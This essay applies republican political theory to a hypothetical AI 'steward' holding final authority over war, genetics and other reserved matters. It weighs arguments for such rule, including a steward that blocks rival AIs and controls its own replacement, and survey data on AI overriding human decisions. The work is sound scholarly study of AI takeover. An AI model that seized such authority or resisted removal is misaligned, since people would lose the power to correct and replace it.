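In Pettit's theory, even a people that fully controls its government is entitled only to its sovereign liberties, not to everything it votes for. These are the choices that every people could make at once without harming the others. After the Treaties of Westphalia in 1648, rulers took these liberties to include almost anything they did at home. Pettit thinks the list must now be much shorter. No country is entitled to encourage antibiotic-resistant bacteria, for instance, because the bacteria will spread to other countries. He expects peoples to settle the list through long debate, under an international order that protects them as they exercise these liberties and may give them resources to do so.

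If humanity were the only people, this definition would hardly limit it, because there would be no other peoples to harm. But Pettit says that no people is entitled to oppress its own citizens, so the assembly still could not claim a right to make genetic changes compulsory.

Future generations are a harder case, because heritable changes affect them most and they cannot vote. One way to extend Pettit's idea is to treat each generation as a people and let it make only those choices that every later generation could also make. A repair that later doctors could reverse would pass this test, but removing a gene from the whole species might not. Two copies of the sickle-cell gene cause the disease, but a single copy gives some protection against malaria. A generation that had eliminated malaria might see no reason to keep the gene, and a later one might need it if malaria returned.

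Applied strictly, this rule would forbid too much. Every generation uses up resources and makes choices that affect which people will be born. Refusing genetic changes also harms people, such as a child born fifty years from now with a disease that the assembly had voted to prevent. Caution is usually fairer to later generations because they can lift a ban more easily than they can undo a change to the species. Under the steward, they could lift the ban only if the steward agreed. Its refusal may protect their genes, but it also takes away a decision that caution would normally have left to them.

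The steward might argue that someone has to represent people who do not exist yet. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies and publishes recommendations. Public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow these recommendations or explain why they will not. A steward could do this job well, perhaps better than any human. But if it also had the final say, it would be judging disputes in which it represented one side. It would also be setting the limits of its own power if it decided where humanity's sovereign liberties ended.

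### Living with others and making one's own laws

Young (2005), in *Self-determination as non-domination*, rejects the idea that self-determination is freedom from outside interference, a view that sovereign liberties can encourage. A powerful neighbour can dominate a people without entering its territory, by controlling the conditions under which it has to act. She argues that the United States dominates Mexico in this way, although it seldom interferes in Mexico's internal affairs. Freedom from outside interference also does not protect women or minorities whom their own government dominates.

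Young starts instead from indigenous peoples. They often live in small communities scattered among other people, and few want a separate state. They want to run their own affairs, including their land and resources, and to have a say in matters they share with their neighbours. On her account, a self-determining group can set its own ends and act on them, as long as it respects those it lives among. Outsiders may demand to negotiate if its actions harm them. All the groups take part as equals in a joint body, which can overrule one of them to stop it from dominating its neighbours or its own members. Weak groups should also get the support they need to take part.

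Young was not writing about AI, but on her account, people whom the genome vote might harm are entitled to a hearing. The steward has no children and no genome, so it can claim a hearing only on behalf of others, such as future generations. It could also pay for scientists and translators so that poorer regions could participate fully in the debate. Her account might therefore give the steward a place in the joint body, but the groups concerned would decide together when to overrule one of their members.

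On other accounts, a people is self-determining only if it makes its own decisions. Young (1979) argued in *Self-Determination As Principle of Justice* that people should participate equally in making the decisions that govern what they do within institutions of cooperation. Jean-Jacques Rousseau similarly held that free citizens obey laws they have made themselves, by voting on what the general will requires. He thought that citizens who lost a vote should conclude that they had been mistaken about the general will. Pettit objects that they will often have good reason to suspect the majority of serving its own interests, and that the majority's will is not theirs in any case.

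People can be free from domination without writing their own laws, and writing them doesn't guarantee that freedom. Suppose the assembly lets an AI system write all the rules on genetic treatments, keeps the power to dismiss it without the system's help, and never needs to. The system dominates nobody, but people are not really the authors of the rules. If the assembly instead writes every rule itself under a steward that could block any of them but never does, people still depend on the steward's permission. Similarly, an adult who lets an accountant manage her money, and can dismiss him, is more independent than one who plans every purchase herself but needs her father's approval. This suggests that authorship is not what makes people free, although it may be valuable for other reasons, such as making the laws feel like their own.

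A people can be the author of its laws and still have expert help, even from outsiders. In *The Social Contract*, Rousseau says that finding the best laws for a people would take a superior intelligence that understood human passions without feeling any of them. He assigns the drafting to a "lawgiver" and mentions that Greek cities often used foreigners. But the lawgiver cannot enact the draft, and the citizens must vote on it freely. An AI system could be a lawgiver of this kind.

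The two accounts would permit different forms of AI help with the genome bill:

| What the AI system does | If people must be free from domination | If people must be authors |
|---|---|---|
| Advises on the effects of a change | Allowed, if others can check its advice | Allowed, if members weigh its reasons themselves |
| Drafts the bill | Allowed, if the assembly can rewrite it | Allowed, if members understand the draft and vote on it |
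| Checks that clinics follow the rules | Allowed, if people can appeal | Allowed, if the rules leave it little to decide |
| Delays a bill until the assembly votes again | Allowed, if the assembly controls the delay | Allowed, since the assembly still decides |
| Writes the rules under a mandate | Allowed, if the assembly can end the mandate without its help | Allowed for technical details only |
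| Has the final say | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The accounts differ most on the AI system that writes the rules under a mandate. Young's later account seems more practical here, since billions of people cannot write detailed rules for gene therapy, and elected assemblies already leave such work to agencies. But the power to end the mandate is useful only if the assembly keeps members or staff who could write the next set of rules.

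## Protection against a single world power

People can dismiss an AI system only if someone can enforce the dismissal. Inside a country, courts and police would usually do so. No world police force protects weak states from strong ones, so republicans have had to look for other protections. In his 2010 article on relations between peoples, Pettit rejected the option of relying on a strong, well-meaning state to keep order for everyone.

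### The benevolent policeman

Suppose one state has by far the strongest armed forces in the world and uses them only to stop other states from attacking or oppressing people. Pettit argued that this state would be the least constrained dominator of all, because the others would adjust to its wishes before it acted. Most states that bully others have to move troops, lose soldiers or give up trade to get their way, which limits how often they interfere. A state that everyone obeys in advance has no such limit. Its kindness doesn't make it more constrained and might make it less so, since states that trust it are less likely to arm themselves against it.

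In 1904 President Theodore Roosevelt told Congress that wrongdoing in Latin America might force the United States to exercise "an international police power". The next year an American official took charge of customs in the Dominican Republic, partly so that European creditors would have no excuse to send warships. The Dominican president had agreed to this, but American warships were already nearby, and it is hard to tell how much they influenced his decision.

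The steward fits Pettit's description closely. It is kind, nobody can resist it, and people would soon learn from its answers to their petitions which requests were not worth making. But its power is narrower than the policeman's, because a state with such forces could use them for anything, while the limited steward can act only on its five reserved matters.

Within those matters, the steward is less constrained than a state would be. A state's citizens pay for its interventions and can get tired of them. In 1973, for example, the US Congress cut off funding for American combat in Indochina. Cambodians had no vote in that decision, but it limited what an American president could do to them. The steward has no taxpayers or voters of its own. Strong states also decline. Britain had the world's most powerful navy in 1900 but had lost that position by 1945. The steward could prevent its own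 decline, because its power over dangerous technologies would let it forbid anyone to build a rival AI.

### What the weak can do

Pettit recommended several less ambitious protections. Weak states can form alliances, and all states can work through international bodies and appeal to shared standards. A state that ignores those standards can lose the esteem of other states.

An alliance protects weak states only if together they are stronger than the state they fear. Suppose twelve small states have a strength of 5 each and a large one has 40. Any nine small states can outmatch it with a combined 45, so it has to keep at least four out of the alliance. A steward with a strength of 100 would not need to divide them, because all twelve together have only 60.

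People can also resist a ruler without weapons, by withholding their labour. In March 1920 rebel troops seized Berlin and installed a new government. Workers held a general strike, many officials refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within days. For as long as the steward needed people to run its power stations and repair its computers, they could ally against it and refuse to work.

International bodies depend on their members to enforce decisions against the strongest members. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and supporting rebels there. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. Pettit himself thought it utopian to expect powerful states to give others an equal stake in such bodies. A body supervising the steward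 could publish findings against it, but could not enforce them without the steward's help.

Shared standards of argument help the weak when the strong want an agreement. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, small island states persuaded much more powerful governments to include a warming limit of 1.5 degrees among the treaty's aims. But the strong can also refuse to argue, as Athenian envoys did in 416 BC when, according to Thucydides, they told the people of Melos that questions of justice arise only between equals in power. The steward would be willing to discuss justice with anyone, so people could still hope to persuade it, but it would also judge whether they had succeeded.

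Losing esteem matters to states that want other states' respect and the trade and alliances that often come with it. The steward would have no peers whose respect it could lose. A kind steward would probably care what people thought of it, but people could not make it keep caring. Argument and esteem would therefore work only while the steward's character stayed good, and people would most need protection if it stopped being good.

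### Nowhere else to go

Pettit has another objection to a single world authority. He thinks an association of free states must let its members leave, and a world state could not, because there would be nowhere else to go.

Being able to leave protects people in two ways. An association that wants to keep its members has a reason to treat them well, and anyone it treats badly can take refuge elsewhere. The philosopher John Locke fled to the Dutch Republic in 1683, when the English government suspected him of involvement in a plot against the king, and returned after the revolution of 1688. Critics of a world government would have no other country to flee to.

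In *A global republic to prevent global domination*, José Luis Martí (2010) replies that Pettit's argument would also count against ordinary states, since nobody has a guaranteed right to leave those. He thinks a republic is legitimate because it protects people from domination, whether or not they can leave. This is a good answer to the claim that no government is legitimate without exit. It is a weaker answer to the worry about refuge, because Locke could escape the state that suspected him even though he could not have escaped living under some state.

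However, the right to leave helps strong states more than weak ones. Wood (2015), in *Republican International Relations*, imagines a league whose members all follow republican principles, may leave at any time and may not coerce one another. Even if every state behaved perfectly, nothing would force the strong ones to continue doing so. To protect its weak members, a league must prevent strong ones from escaping its rules by leaving. But a league that nobody can leave needs some other check on its own power.

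The steward makes it harder for people to leave its rule than a world state would have to. They could only go to space, and the settlement of space is one of the steward's reserved matters, so they would need its permission. A time limit could partly make up for this. The steward's mandate could lapse unless people renewed it, as with the authority that Rost describes, but someone would still need the power to remove the steward once the mandate lapsed.

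### Ronzoni's three aims

These difficulties are part of a wider conflict within republicanism. Ronzoni (2017) argues that republican institutions should have three aims:

- to avoid concentrating too much power in one place
- to bring informal power, such as a large company's hold over a poor country, under institutional control
- to encourage an active and watchful citizenry

She finds that these aims often conflict. At the global level, they do not determine whether republicans should want a world government, a world of states or something else.

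The aims conflict when, for example, a company threatens to move its factories out of any country that raises its safety standards. A world regulator could make the threat useless by setting one standard everywhere, but it would have power over every country. Dividing its work among twenty specialised agencies would spread that power out, but few citizens could keep track of them all, and the company could play the agencies off against one another. If each country sets its own standard, citizens can watch the people who decide, but those people have to worry about the company leaving.

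Applying the three aims to the steward, a world republic and the present system of states gives roughly these scores:

| Aim | Steward | World republic | Present states |
|---|---|---|---|
| No excessive concentration of power | Poor: one agent has the last word and controls its own replacement | Fair: one central authority, but courts, elections and member states limit it | Fair: no state can overrule all the others, but a few can push most of them around |
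| Informal power under rules | Fair: it can restrain states and companies on its five matters, but nobody can restrain it | Good: it can make rules for the strong, and people can change the rules | Poor: strong states and mobile companies escape many rules |
| Active and watchful citizenry | Poor: people can watch the steward but cannot act on what they see | Poor to fair: people can vote, but the government is remote | Mixed: good in some democracies, very poor under dictators |

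The steward can stop an arms race, but it has no authority over tax competition or workplace rules, where companies put the most pressure on governments. Giving it that authority would improve its score for informal power but would also concentrate more power in the steward.

A world republic's main weakness is its distance from its citizens. In a world assembly of 600 members, each member would represent more than 13 million people, about five times as many as a member of India's lower house. In *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?* (2024), Ronzoni argues that people can preserve their freedom only if government is close to them, its decisions are fairly easy to follow, and they monitor it. She thinks these conditions are hard to meet under a distant world government or a complicated system of many global bodies. She would therefore strengthen states, with enough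 international rules to stop companies and other states from dominating them. For example, governments might agree to limit how freely money can move across borders.

The steward's subjects could still argue about domestic matters such as schools and taxes, where their votes would count. But they would have little reason to study arms control or genetics if their conclusions could never bind anyone, and if the steward rarely made mistakes, they would get little practice in noticing them.

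A world republic does at least as well as the steward on each of Ronzoni's aims. Someone who accepts those aims and wants a world authority therefore has reason to prefer the republic, if people could set one up and keep it working. Republicans disagree about whether people could do this and whether they should want to.

### The dispute over a world republic

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known warning against a world state in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that laws lose force as the territory under one government grows, and that a single power that absorbed all the others would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. Kant also thought it would be rational for states to form a world republic. Since they would not accept one, he settled for a league of free states that would prevent war.

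Martí thinks republicans have adopted the fear of a single world power without examining it. His argument starts from problems such as climate change and pandemics, which require a common course of action even though people disagree about what it should be. Voluntary cooperation often fails, as it does over company taxes, and strong states usually get their way when they bargain freely with weak ones. Martí adds that foreign companies and governments can dominate individuals directly, so protecting states from one another is not enough.

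One alternative is to divide authority among many separate global bodies, with none in charge. Martí expects such bodies to quarrel over who is responsible for what, or to blame one another when nobody acts. He instead wants a highly decentralised federation with a constitution, separated powers and a central way to settle disputes. States would keep control over many issues.

He says that a constitution and the dispersal of power would prevent tyranny, but he deliberately avoids describing the institutions in detail, and the danger depends on those details. A constitution limits a government only if someone can stop officials who break it. In a federation, member states that kept their own police and tax collectors could refuse to cooperate, but refusing would be much riskier if the central government controlled all the armed forces.

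Wood makes the stronger claim that anyone who accepts republican freedom must work towards a world state. He considers two ways to stop states from dominating one another. One is to make them equally powerful, which would mean breaking up large countries, perhaps against their inhabitants' wishes. The other is to arm weak states, which would also be dangerous because most modern weapons, and much of the research behind cyber-defence, can be used for attack as well as defence. Even a country that nobody could invade might have to give in to economic pressure.

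The remaining option is a common authority above states, which Wood wants to keep minimal. It would protect each state's sovereign liberties, guarantee help against extreme poverty and leave nearly everything else alone. He suggests starting with a group of countries that already trust one another, such as the members of NATO. He expects small neighbours to join quickly for protection, partly because they would suddenly have a huge neighbour over which they had no control. He admits that domination might increase during this stage, but expects the increase to be temporary as long as any country can join.

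Wood says that the people whom a world state watches should watch it in turn, by contesting its decisions in court, in the press and through protests. He does not require their approval beforehand. Such a state would resemble the limited steward, with few powers and little involvement in private life. But people must be able to change the state's decisions by contesting them, while the steward can hear every complaint and still refuse to change its decision. A world state that controlled everyone's armed forces could also refuse, so Wood's proposal needs a better account of what would make it change its decisions.

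Tóth (2025), in *Why Civic Republicanism Remains a Statist Theory*, argues that both sides of this debate pay too much attention to non-domination. Republicans have also traditionally believed that free institutions last only if citizens are virtuous and patriotic. This gives them a reason to prefer institutions with a record of producing such citizens, and to build on whatever loyalty is already strongest. That was once loyalty to cities, and Tóth thinks it is now loyalty to states. Republicans could consistently support a stronger global authority only once people's attachment to humanity had begun to outweigh attachment to their own states.

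The shift from cities to states also suggests that loyalty to political institutions can develop after they are founded. Few people in 1850 thought of themselves mainly as Italians, but schools, military service and elections in a united Italy helped to change that. The founders of a world republic might have to create it before most of its citizens felt any loyalty to it. Tóth's argument gives republicans good reason to expect this to be risky, but does not show that it could never work.

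### How the objections apply to a steward

Some objections to a world state are weaker when applied to an AI steward. Kant expected distance to weaken the laws, but an AI system could work everywhere at once and talk to anyone in their own language. Pettit doubts that states could ever be persuaded to give up their sovereignty to a world state, but a powerful enough steward would not need to persuade them. It also would not need patriotic citizens to keep it running, as Tóth thinks a world state would.

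These advantages make the steward more practical but also harder to escape. If Kant was right, a human world despotism would eventually fall apart, and its subjects would have another chance to govern themselves. They would not get that chance under a steward that never lost control. A world republic would weaken if its citizens stopped caring about it, so its officials would have a reason to keep them involved. The steward would not have that reason, because it could keep governing without anyone's involvement.

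The objection about tyranny is also stronger against the steward than against a world republic. A human despot depends on generals and guards who could change sides, but the steward might not. A world republic would have elections, at least at the start, so people could replace its leaders before they became tyrants.

In a note to her 2017 article, Ronzoni points out that gradual reform works like a controlled experiment, because people can reverse it if it goes badly. Governments could build a world republic this way, for example by giving a global court one new power at a time and taking back any power it misused. They could also give an AI system more authority in small steps. But once the system controlled its own replacement, they could no longer reverse these steps without its agreement.

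### Several stewards

If the problem is that one agent outmatches everyone, having several stewards check one another might help, depending on how they share power.

If each region of the world had its own steward, people could move between regions, and a steward that wanted to keep its population would have a reason to treat them well. Until the late sixteenth century, Russian peasants could leave their landlord around St George's Day each November if they had paid what they owed. This gave them some bargaining power, which they lost when the state tied them to the land. But a peasant who left usually went to work for another landlord, and someone who left one steward would likewise come under another.

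The regional stewards would also have to defend their regions, which raises Wood's worry about equally armed states. A system that could protect one region's computers could probably also attack another's. Even if all the stewards were kind, they might start an arms race because none could be sure of the others' intentions, whereas a single kind steward would at least keep the peace.

Alternatively, three stewards could share authority over the whole world. Suppose that each objects to one human decision in ten, independently of the others. If any one of them can block a decision, they will block

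1 − 0.9³ = 0.271,

or about 27 per cent of decisions, so people would be worse off than under a single steward. If all three must object, they will block 0.1³, or one decision in a thousand. But if the stewards are copies of the same AI model, they may all object to the same decisions. They would then block one in ten under either rule, and having three of them would make no difference.

Even if the stewards blocked only one decision in a thousand, they would still have a power that nobody else controlled. Wood makes a similar point about foreign aid. A poor country that depends on one donor is at that donor's mercy, and spreading the aid among several donors makes help more reliable. But all the donors could still withdraw, and people are still not free if they are subject to several uncontrolled powers instead of one.

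Rivals can also make deals at other people's expense. Martí observes that great powers often divide the world into areas of influence, and that when they quarrel, they make weaker states take sides. In October 1944 Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin met in Moscow and agreed on percentages of influence in south-eastern Europe. They gave the Soviet Union 90 per cent in Romania and Britain 90 per cent in Greece, without consulting the Romanians or the Greeks. Rival stewards could make a similar deal over humanity.

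People would gain more from having several stewards if they had enough strength of their own to decide a conflict between them. In the earlier example, humanity, with a strength of 60, was too weak to resist a steward with 100. If that steward were split into two rivals with 50 each, a united humanity would be stronger than either alone and could easily defeat one with the other's help. Only the two together could overpower humanity, so its freedom would depend on stopping them from combining.

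If humanity's strength were only 30 and each steward's were 50, humanity could still help one steward remove the other, because their combined strength would be 80. Humanity would then be weaker than the remaining steward, so it could choose which steward ruled it but could not avoid being ruled by one.

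## Whether the loss could be justified

Someone can agree that a steward would dominate humanity and still want one, because people can suffer worse things than domination. The Second World War killed roughly 70 million people. A steward with final authority over war and peace could prevent another war like it.

Part of the case for a steward is itself republican. In August 1990 Iraq overran Kuwait in two days, and Kuwaitis got their country back only because much stronger states chose to fight for it. If the steward stopped every invasion, small countries would depend on the steward, but no longer on the choices of their neighbours or distant great powers. The steward could also stop any laboratory from making a virus that might kill most of humanity. No government can do that alone, since the laboratory might be in another country.

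Republicans have left room for this kind of argument. Pettit wrote in 2010 that dominating a group may have "compensating effects" if the group serves only a few of its members, because controlling it may free the rest. Laborde and Ronzoni, whom Gädeke quotes, allow that breaching a state's freedom might be necessary "for the sake of the overall minimisation of domination". They were all thinking of failed states and oppressive governments, but a defender of the steward could say that humanity is in a similar position, since a few governments decide whether there will be a nuclear war and everyone else has to bear the consequences.

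The limited steward could do less for people with bad governments. The original case assumes that human courts protect everyone's basic liberties, but in reality many courts answer to a dictator. To change that, the steward would need power over police, prisons and judges. It could then interfere in private life, so each person would again be living under a kind master.

Ending war could help dictators, because a steward that stopped every civil war would also stop every armed revolution. After Napoleon's defeat, Europe's great powers kept the peace partly by putting down uprisings. Austrian troops ended a constitutional government in Naples in 1821, and French troops ended one in Spain in 1823. A steward could allow some revolutions, but people would still die in wars, and the steward would be choosing which governments survived.

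### Gädeke's replies

Gädeke gives three reasons to doubt that good effects could justify dominating a state. The first is that the gains and losses are hard to weigh. A government that gives its citizens no say may still protect them from powerful foreigners by keeping the currency stable and enforcing contracts. An outsider that takes control may weaken this protection or strengthen those who were already powerful. Critics of democracy promotion, for example, argue that when foreign powers impose elections, established elites often benefit while economic questions drop out of politics. Anyone who claims that the gains outweigh the losses therefore has to compare individual with collective domination in politics, the economy and culture. For the steward, they would have to say how many civil war deaths it would need to prevent to make up for one people's inability to overthrow its dictator.

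This is a good reason for caution, but people often have to compare very different things, and the answer can be obvious when one side is large enough.

Gädeke also asks who would decide whether the trade was worth making. On her view, an outsider powerful enough to decide this alone already dominates people, even before it interferes with them. A good reason for the decision does not change this, because it gives people no way to check the outsider's power. Suppose an AI company concluded that humanity would be better off under a steward and could install one without asking. The company would already dominate everyone, even if it decided not to install the steward.

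Gädeke is right that a moral justification cannot turn domination into something else. But it might still be right to dominate people. After a shipwreck, the one survivor with a gun might take charge of the lifeboat's water and ration it until help comes. The others are in his power and cannot check how he uses that power, yet he may be doing the right thing if they would otherwise drink all the water on the first day. A defender of the steward can accept everything Gädeke says about who decides and still claim that humanity's situation is like the lifeboat's.

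Her remaining reply is that domination is a lasting relation, while interference is an event. Nobody can use domination for one purpose and then give it up, and its effects are harder to predict than those of a single act. Two invasions that stopped mass killing illustrate the difference. In December 1971 India defeated the Pakistani army, which had been killing civilians on a huge scale in what became Bangladesh, and Indian troops left within about three months. In January 1979 Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia, where their rule had killed well over a million people, but it stayed as an occupier for ten years.

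Gädeke thinks outsiders may interfere when they act under common institutions that do not themselves dominate anyone. So an argument for stopping a particular war or virus is not enough to support the steward. It might instead support a single intervention, or a body that has the power to intervene but that people can control. A defender of the steward has to explain why neither would be enough.

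### If the alternative is extinction

Suppose that without a steward, some weapon or virus would certainly kill everyone. There would then be little reason to refuse one, because dead people have neither individual nor collective freedom. Whoever installed the steward would still have dominated everyone else, but most people would prefer that to dying. Only the point about lasting relations would still matter much, since a danger that will last for fifty years justifies at most fifty years of stewardship.

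In practice, nobody can be certain of extinction in advance, so people would have to consider the odds. Let a free future be worth 1, a future under the steward be worth *s*, and extinction be worth 0. If the chance of extinction is *p* without the steward and *q* with it, the steward is the better bet when

*s*(1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*.

If collective domination makes the future 10 per cent worse and the steward leaves a 2 per cent risk, the expected value of the future with the steward is 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882, relative to a safe future without domination. The steward is then worth having if the risk without it is above 11.8 per cent. This threshold falls to about 3 per cent if domination makes the future only 1 per cent worse, and rises to about 41 per cent if it makes the future 40 per cent worse. The answer therefore depends heavily on how bad collective domination is, which is hard to measure.

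People would also have to consider other ways to reduce the risk, because the threat of extinction justifies a steward only if nothing less dominating would work nearly as well. Suppose the risk is 15 per cent if nobody does anything. Doing nothing then scores 0.85, and the steward scores 0.882. But a treaty with strict inspections, or an AI system that a world assembly could overrule, would leave people the final say and would score 0.96 if it cut the risk to 4 per cent.

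### Luck's defence of being dominated

Luck accepts Sparrow's claim that a friendly superintelligence would dominate humanity, but doubts that this is a reason not to want one. Luck argues that a perfectly good God who could intervene in human affairs would also have uncontrolled power over everyone, even if he never used it. People could not overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. By Sparrow's reasoning, nobody should want God to exist. But many people do want this, including some who don't believe in him, and Luck thinks they have to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

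Some people would accept the conclusion instead. The philosopher Thomas Nagel has written that he hopes there is no God, because he does not want the universe to be like that. Hoping that God exists also differs from putting a being in charge, as particular people would do if they decided to build a steward.

Luck then compares two futures. In both, AI makes humanity rich and decadent, and humans decide to attack any alien civilisation that might become a rival. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI stops the attack. The second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it. Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be while something could still stop them when it was right to do so.

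This example is in one way more convincing for a whole people than for a single person. Police who answer to a man's fellow citizens can stop him from committing murder, so he does not need a master, but if all of humanity plans a massacre, no other humans are left to stop it. Still, the example justifies only a power to stop attacks that no people is entitled to make, which is much narrower than the steward's power. The steward also decides which treatments a couple may have and whether people may settle Mars, and most such choices would not harm aliens.

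Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents need some unchecked power over their children to care for them properly, but should dominate them as little as possible. Gheaus's argument is more useful for deciding how much power a steward should have than whether there should be one. Children grow up, and the law ends their parents' authority at a fixed age whether or not the parents think they are ready. Luck avoids claiming that humanity is too immature to govern itself, a claim colonial governments often made about their subjects.

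Luck compares developing superintelligence to boarding a plane. If the best possible outcome is a hijacking that everyone survives, passengers can refuse to board without asking about the odds. A footnote adds the most important qualification, which is that this assumes the other options are no worse. People might board that plane to escape an erupting volcano. Sparrow's argument likewise gives people a reason to avoid a friendly superintelligence, but it cannot settle what they should do if someone else is about to build an unfriendly one.

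### Voting a steward in

Humanity might choose a steward by referendum rather than have a company or government impose one. People have voted for a master before, as when French voters in November 1852 approved making Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte emperor, by an official count of about 7.8 million to 250,000. But he had seized power in a coup the year before and his officials ran the vote, so the margin is poor evidence of what people wanted.

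Suppose 70 per cent of voters say yes to the steward in a fair vote. Those who agreed may have no grounds to complain later, but the steward still dominates them, just as someone who sells himself into slavery is still a slave. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the law should not enforce such a sale, because a person who makes it uses his freedom to give up all his later freedom. A defender of the steward could answer that voters would be giving up control of only five matters and keeping their private lives, but this loss, though much less drastic than slavery, would still be permanent.

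The 30 per cent who voted no have a stronger complaint. The losers in an ordinary election have reason to accept the result, partly because they can try to win the next one. Under a global steward, the losers cannot leave, and if the steward controls its own replacement, they may never get another vote that counts.

Even a unanimous vote would bind only the people who took part. Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* that a man who could give away his own freedom still could not give away his children's. If adults' ages are spread evenly over sixty years, then thirty years after the vote half of all adults will have been too young to take part or not yet born. If 70 per cent of adults had voted for the steward, only 35 per cent of those living by then would have done so, and after sixty years none would have.

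Humanity could hold a new vote every twenty years. That would give each generation a say, but only if a majority could vote to remove the steward and the steward could not overrule the result.

### What people tell pollsters

Real opinion polls give some idea of whether people would vote for a steward. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, surveyed American adults for the Pew Research Center. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the results of a poll of younger American voters, which the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, questioned people in 69 countries for the ninth round of its Global Dialogues. Their most relevant questions, in shortened form, were:

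| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues | 5,023 US adults, June 2025 | What role should AI play in decisions about how to govern the country? | None 60%, a big or small role 27% |
| Rasmussen Reports | 1,496 likely US voters under 40, October–November 2025 | Should an advanced AI system take over most public policy decisions from human lawmakers? | Support 41%, oppose 49% |
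| Rasmussen Reports | The same voters | Should it control all of the world's largest militaries, in order to reduce deaths in war? | Support 35%, oppose 56% |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 1,103 people in 69 countries | How would you most like community decisions to be handled? | An AI decides for me 3.7%, a human decides for me 8.4%, an AI helps me understand and I decide 49.7% |
| Collective Intelligence Project | The same people | If AI decided more accurately than humans, should it decide the rules everyone lives under? | Never 65.8% |

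The question about armies comes closest to describing the steward. More than a third of the younger American voters supported the idea, which is a lot for such a radical proposal, but the wording probably helped. The question began with a reference to current wars around the world, including in Ukraine. The question about lawmakers began with a statement that many Americans were unhappy with their politicians and officials. Neither question specified whether people could take the power back.

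Wording matters in other surveys too. In a survey by Spain's IE University, 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing some of their national parliamentarians with an AI (The Jakarta Post, 2026). *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that more than 60 per cent of people in a 2024 study would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians three-quarters. If these shares worked like votes, politicians could overrule the AI whenever more than two-thirds of them agreed. The AI would have real influence, but unlike the steward, it could not overrule a united parliament.

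People also seem to separate being good at deciding from having the right to decide. In the 69-country survey, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, about ten times the share who wanted an AI to decide for them. At least 45 per cent of every demographic group endorsed the explanation that humans should decide because the decisions affect them. This is close to the republican view that competence does not give anyone a right to rule. However, in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025), 28 per cent agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

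Some support for government by AI may come from dissatisfaction with government by people. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), an experiment with 3,594 people about decisions on tax, welfare and bail, participants tended to agree that their country was losing control over important government decisions (an average of 4.86 on a scale from 1 to 7). But 49 per cent wanted less AI in government and 19.3 per cent wanted more. People are also warier of those who would build a steward than of AI itself. Agnew, the Collective Intelligence Project's research director, reported that 36.9 per cent distrusted AI companies and 15.5 per cent distrusted AI chatbots.

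None of these surveys is close to representative of humanity. The 69-country survey recruited people online, two-thirds of respondents were under 35, and its organisers say it does not represent any nation's opinion. Opinions may also change quickly as AI improves. More fundamentally, people who tell a pollster they like an idea have not agreed to be bound by it. Surveys matter most on Stilz's view, which depends on what people think of the institutions over them. On her view, if about two-thirds of people would still say "never" after thinking it over, a steward would wrong those people however well it governed.

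### The sacred trust

A defender might say that the steward should rule only until humanity is ready to govern itself. The League of Nations made the same promise about its mandates, the former German and Ottoman territories that Britain, France and other powers governed after the First World War. Its Covenant called the well-being and development of the people there "a sacred trust of civilisation". Each governing power had to send an annual report to a commission in Geneva, which could question officials and criticise them publicly but could not inspect the territories or give orders. Inhabitants had to send their petitions to the commission through the government they were complaining about.

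In 1945 the United Nations replaced these mandates with a trusteeship system, which eventually covered eleven territories. The UN Charter made self-government or independence one of the system's aims. A Trusteeship Council could receive petitions directly and send missions to inspect conditions, and half of its members governed no trust territory. In one case the UN also set a deadline, giving Italy ten years from 1950 to prepare Somaliland for independence. Somalia became independent on 1 July 1960.

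Supervision worked much less well against a power that refused to leave. South Africa governed South West Africa, now Namibia, under a League of Nations mandate and refused to place it under the UN trusteeship system. The UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, and the International Court of Justice advised in 1971 that South Africa's presence was illegal, but Namibia did not become independent until 1990. South Africa gave way only after years of guerrilla war, foreign pressure and a costly conflict in neighbouring Angola. Nobody could put that kind of pressure on a steward that outmatched everyone.

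By 1960 most governments had rejected the idea that peoples must qualify for freedom. That December the General Assembly passed Resolution 1514 by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions, including Britain, France and the United States. It declared that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". The people who judged whether a colony was ready had usually also decided how much to prepare it. When the Belgian Congo became independent in June 1960, it had no more than about thirty Congolese university graduates. Some people took the civil conflict that soon followed as proof that independence had come too early, but Belgium had run the schools that could have prepared more Congolese to govern.

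The resolution does not settle the steward's case, because the steward could argue that the danger is greater. A newly independent country that governs itself badly mostly harms its own people and can recover, whereas humanity may not get another chance if it mishandles a deadly virus. This makes a ban on waiting for readiness harder to defend in the steward's case. But the steward could use this reason for ever, since people will not forget how to make dangerous viruses. While it had the last word on dangerous technologies, humans would also get little practice in handling them, so the steward, like Belgium, would help cause the unreadiness it gave as its reason for staying.

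### What would make it temporary

In an emergency, a consul in ancient Rome could appoint a dictator, who had sweeping powers for up to six months and then stepped down. The system worked for about three centuries, partly because the dictator's soldiers were citizens who expected him to go. But no one could make the later dictators leave. Sulla, who had taken Rome with an army loyal to him, became dictator with no time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

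A time limit also does little to constrain a ruler who controls its renewal. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without it for four years. By 1937 the Nazis were the only legal party, and their parliament renewed the law. A stewardship would therefore have to lapse unless people voted to continue it, and the steward could not be allowed any power over who voted, who counted the votes or what people could read before voting.

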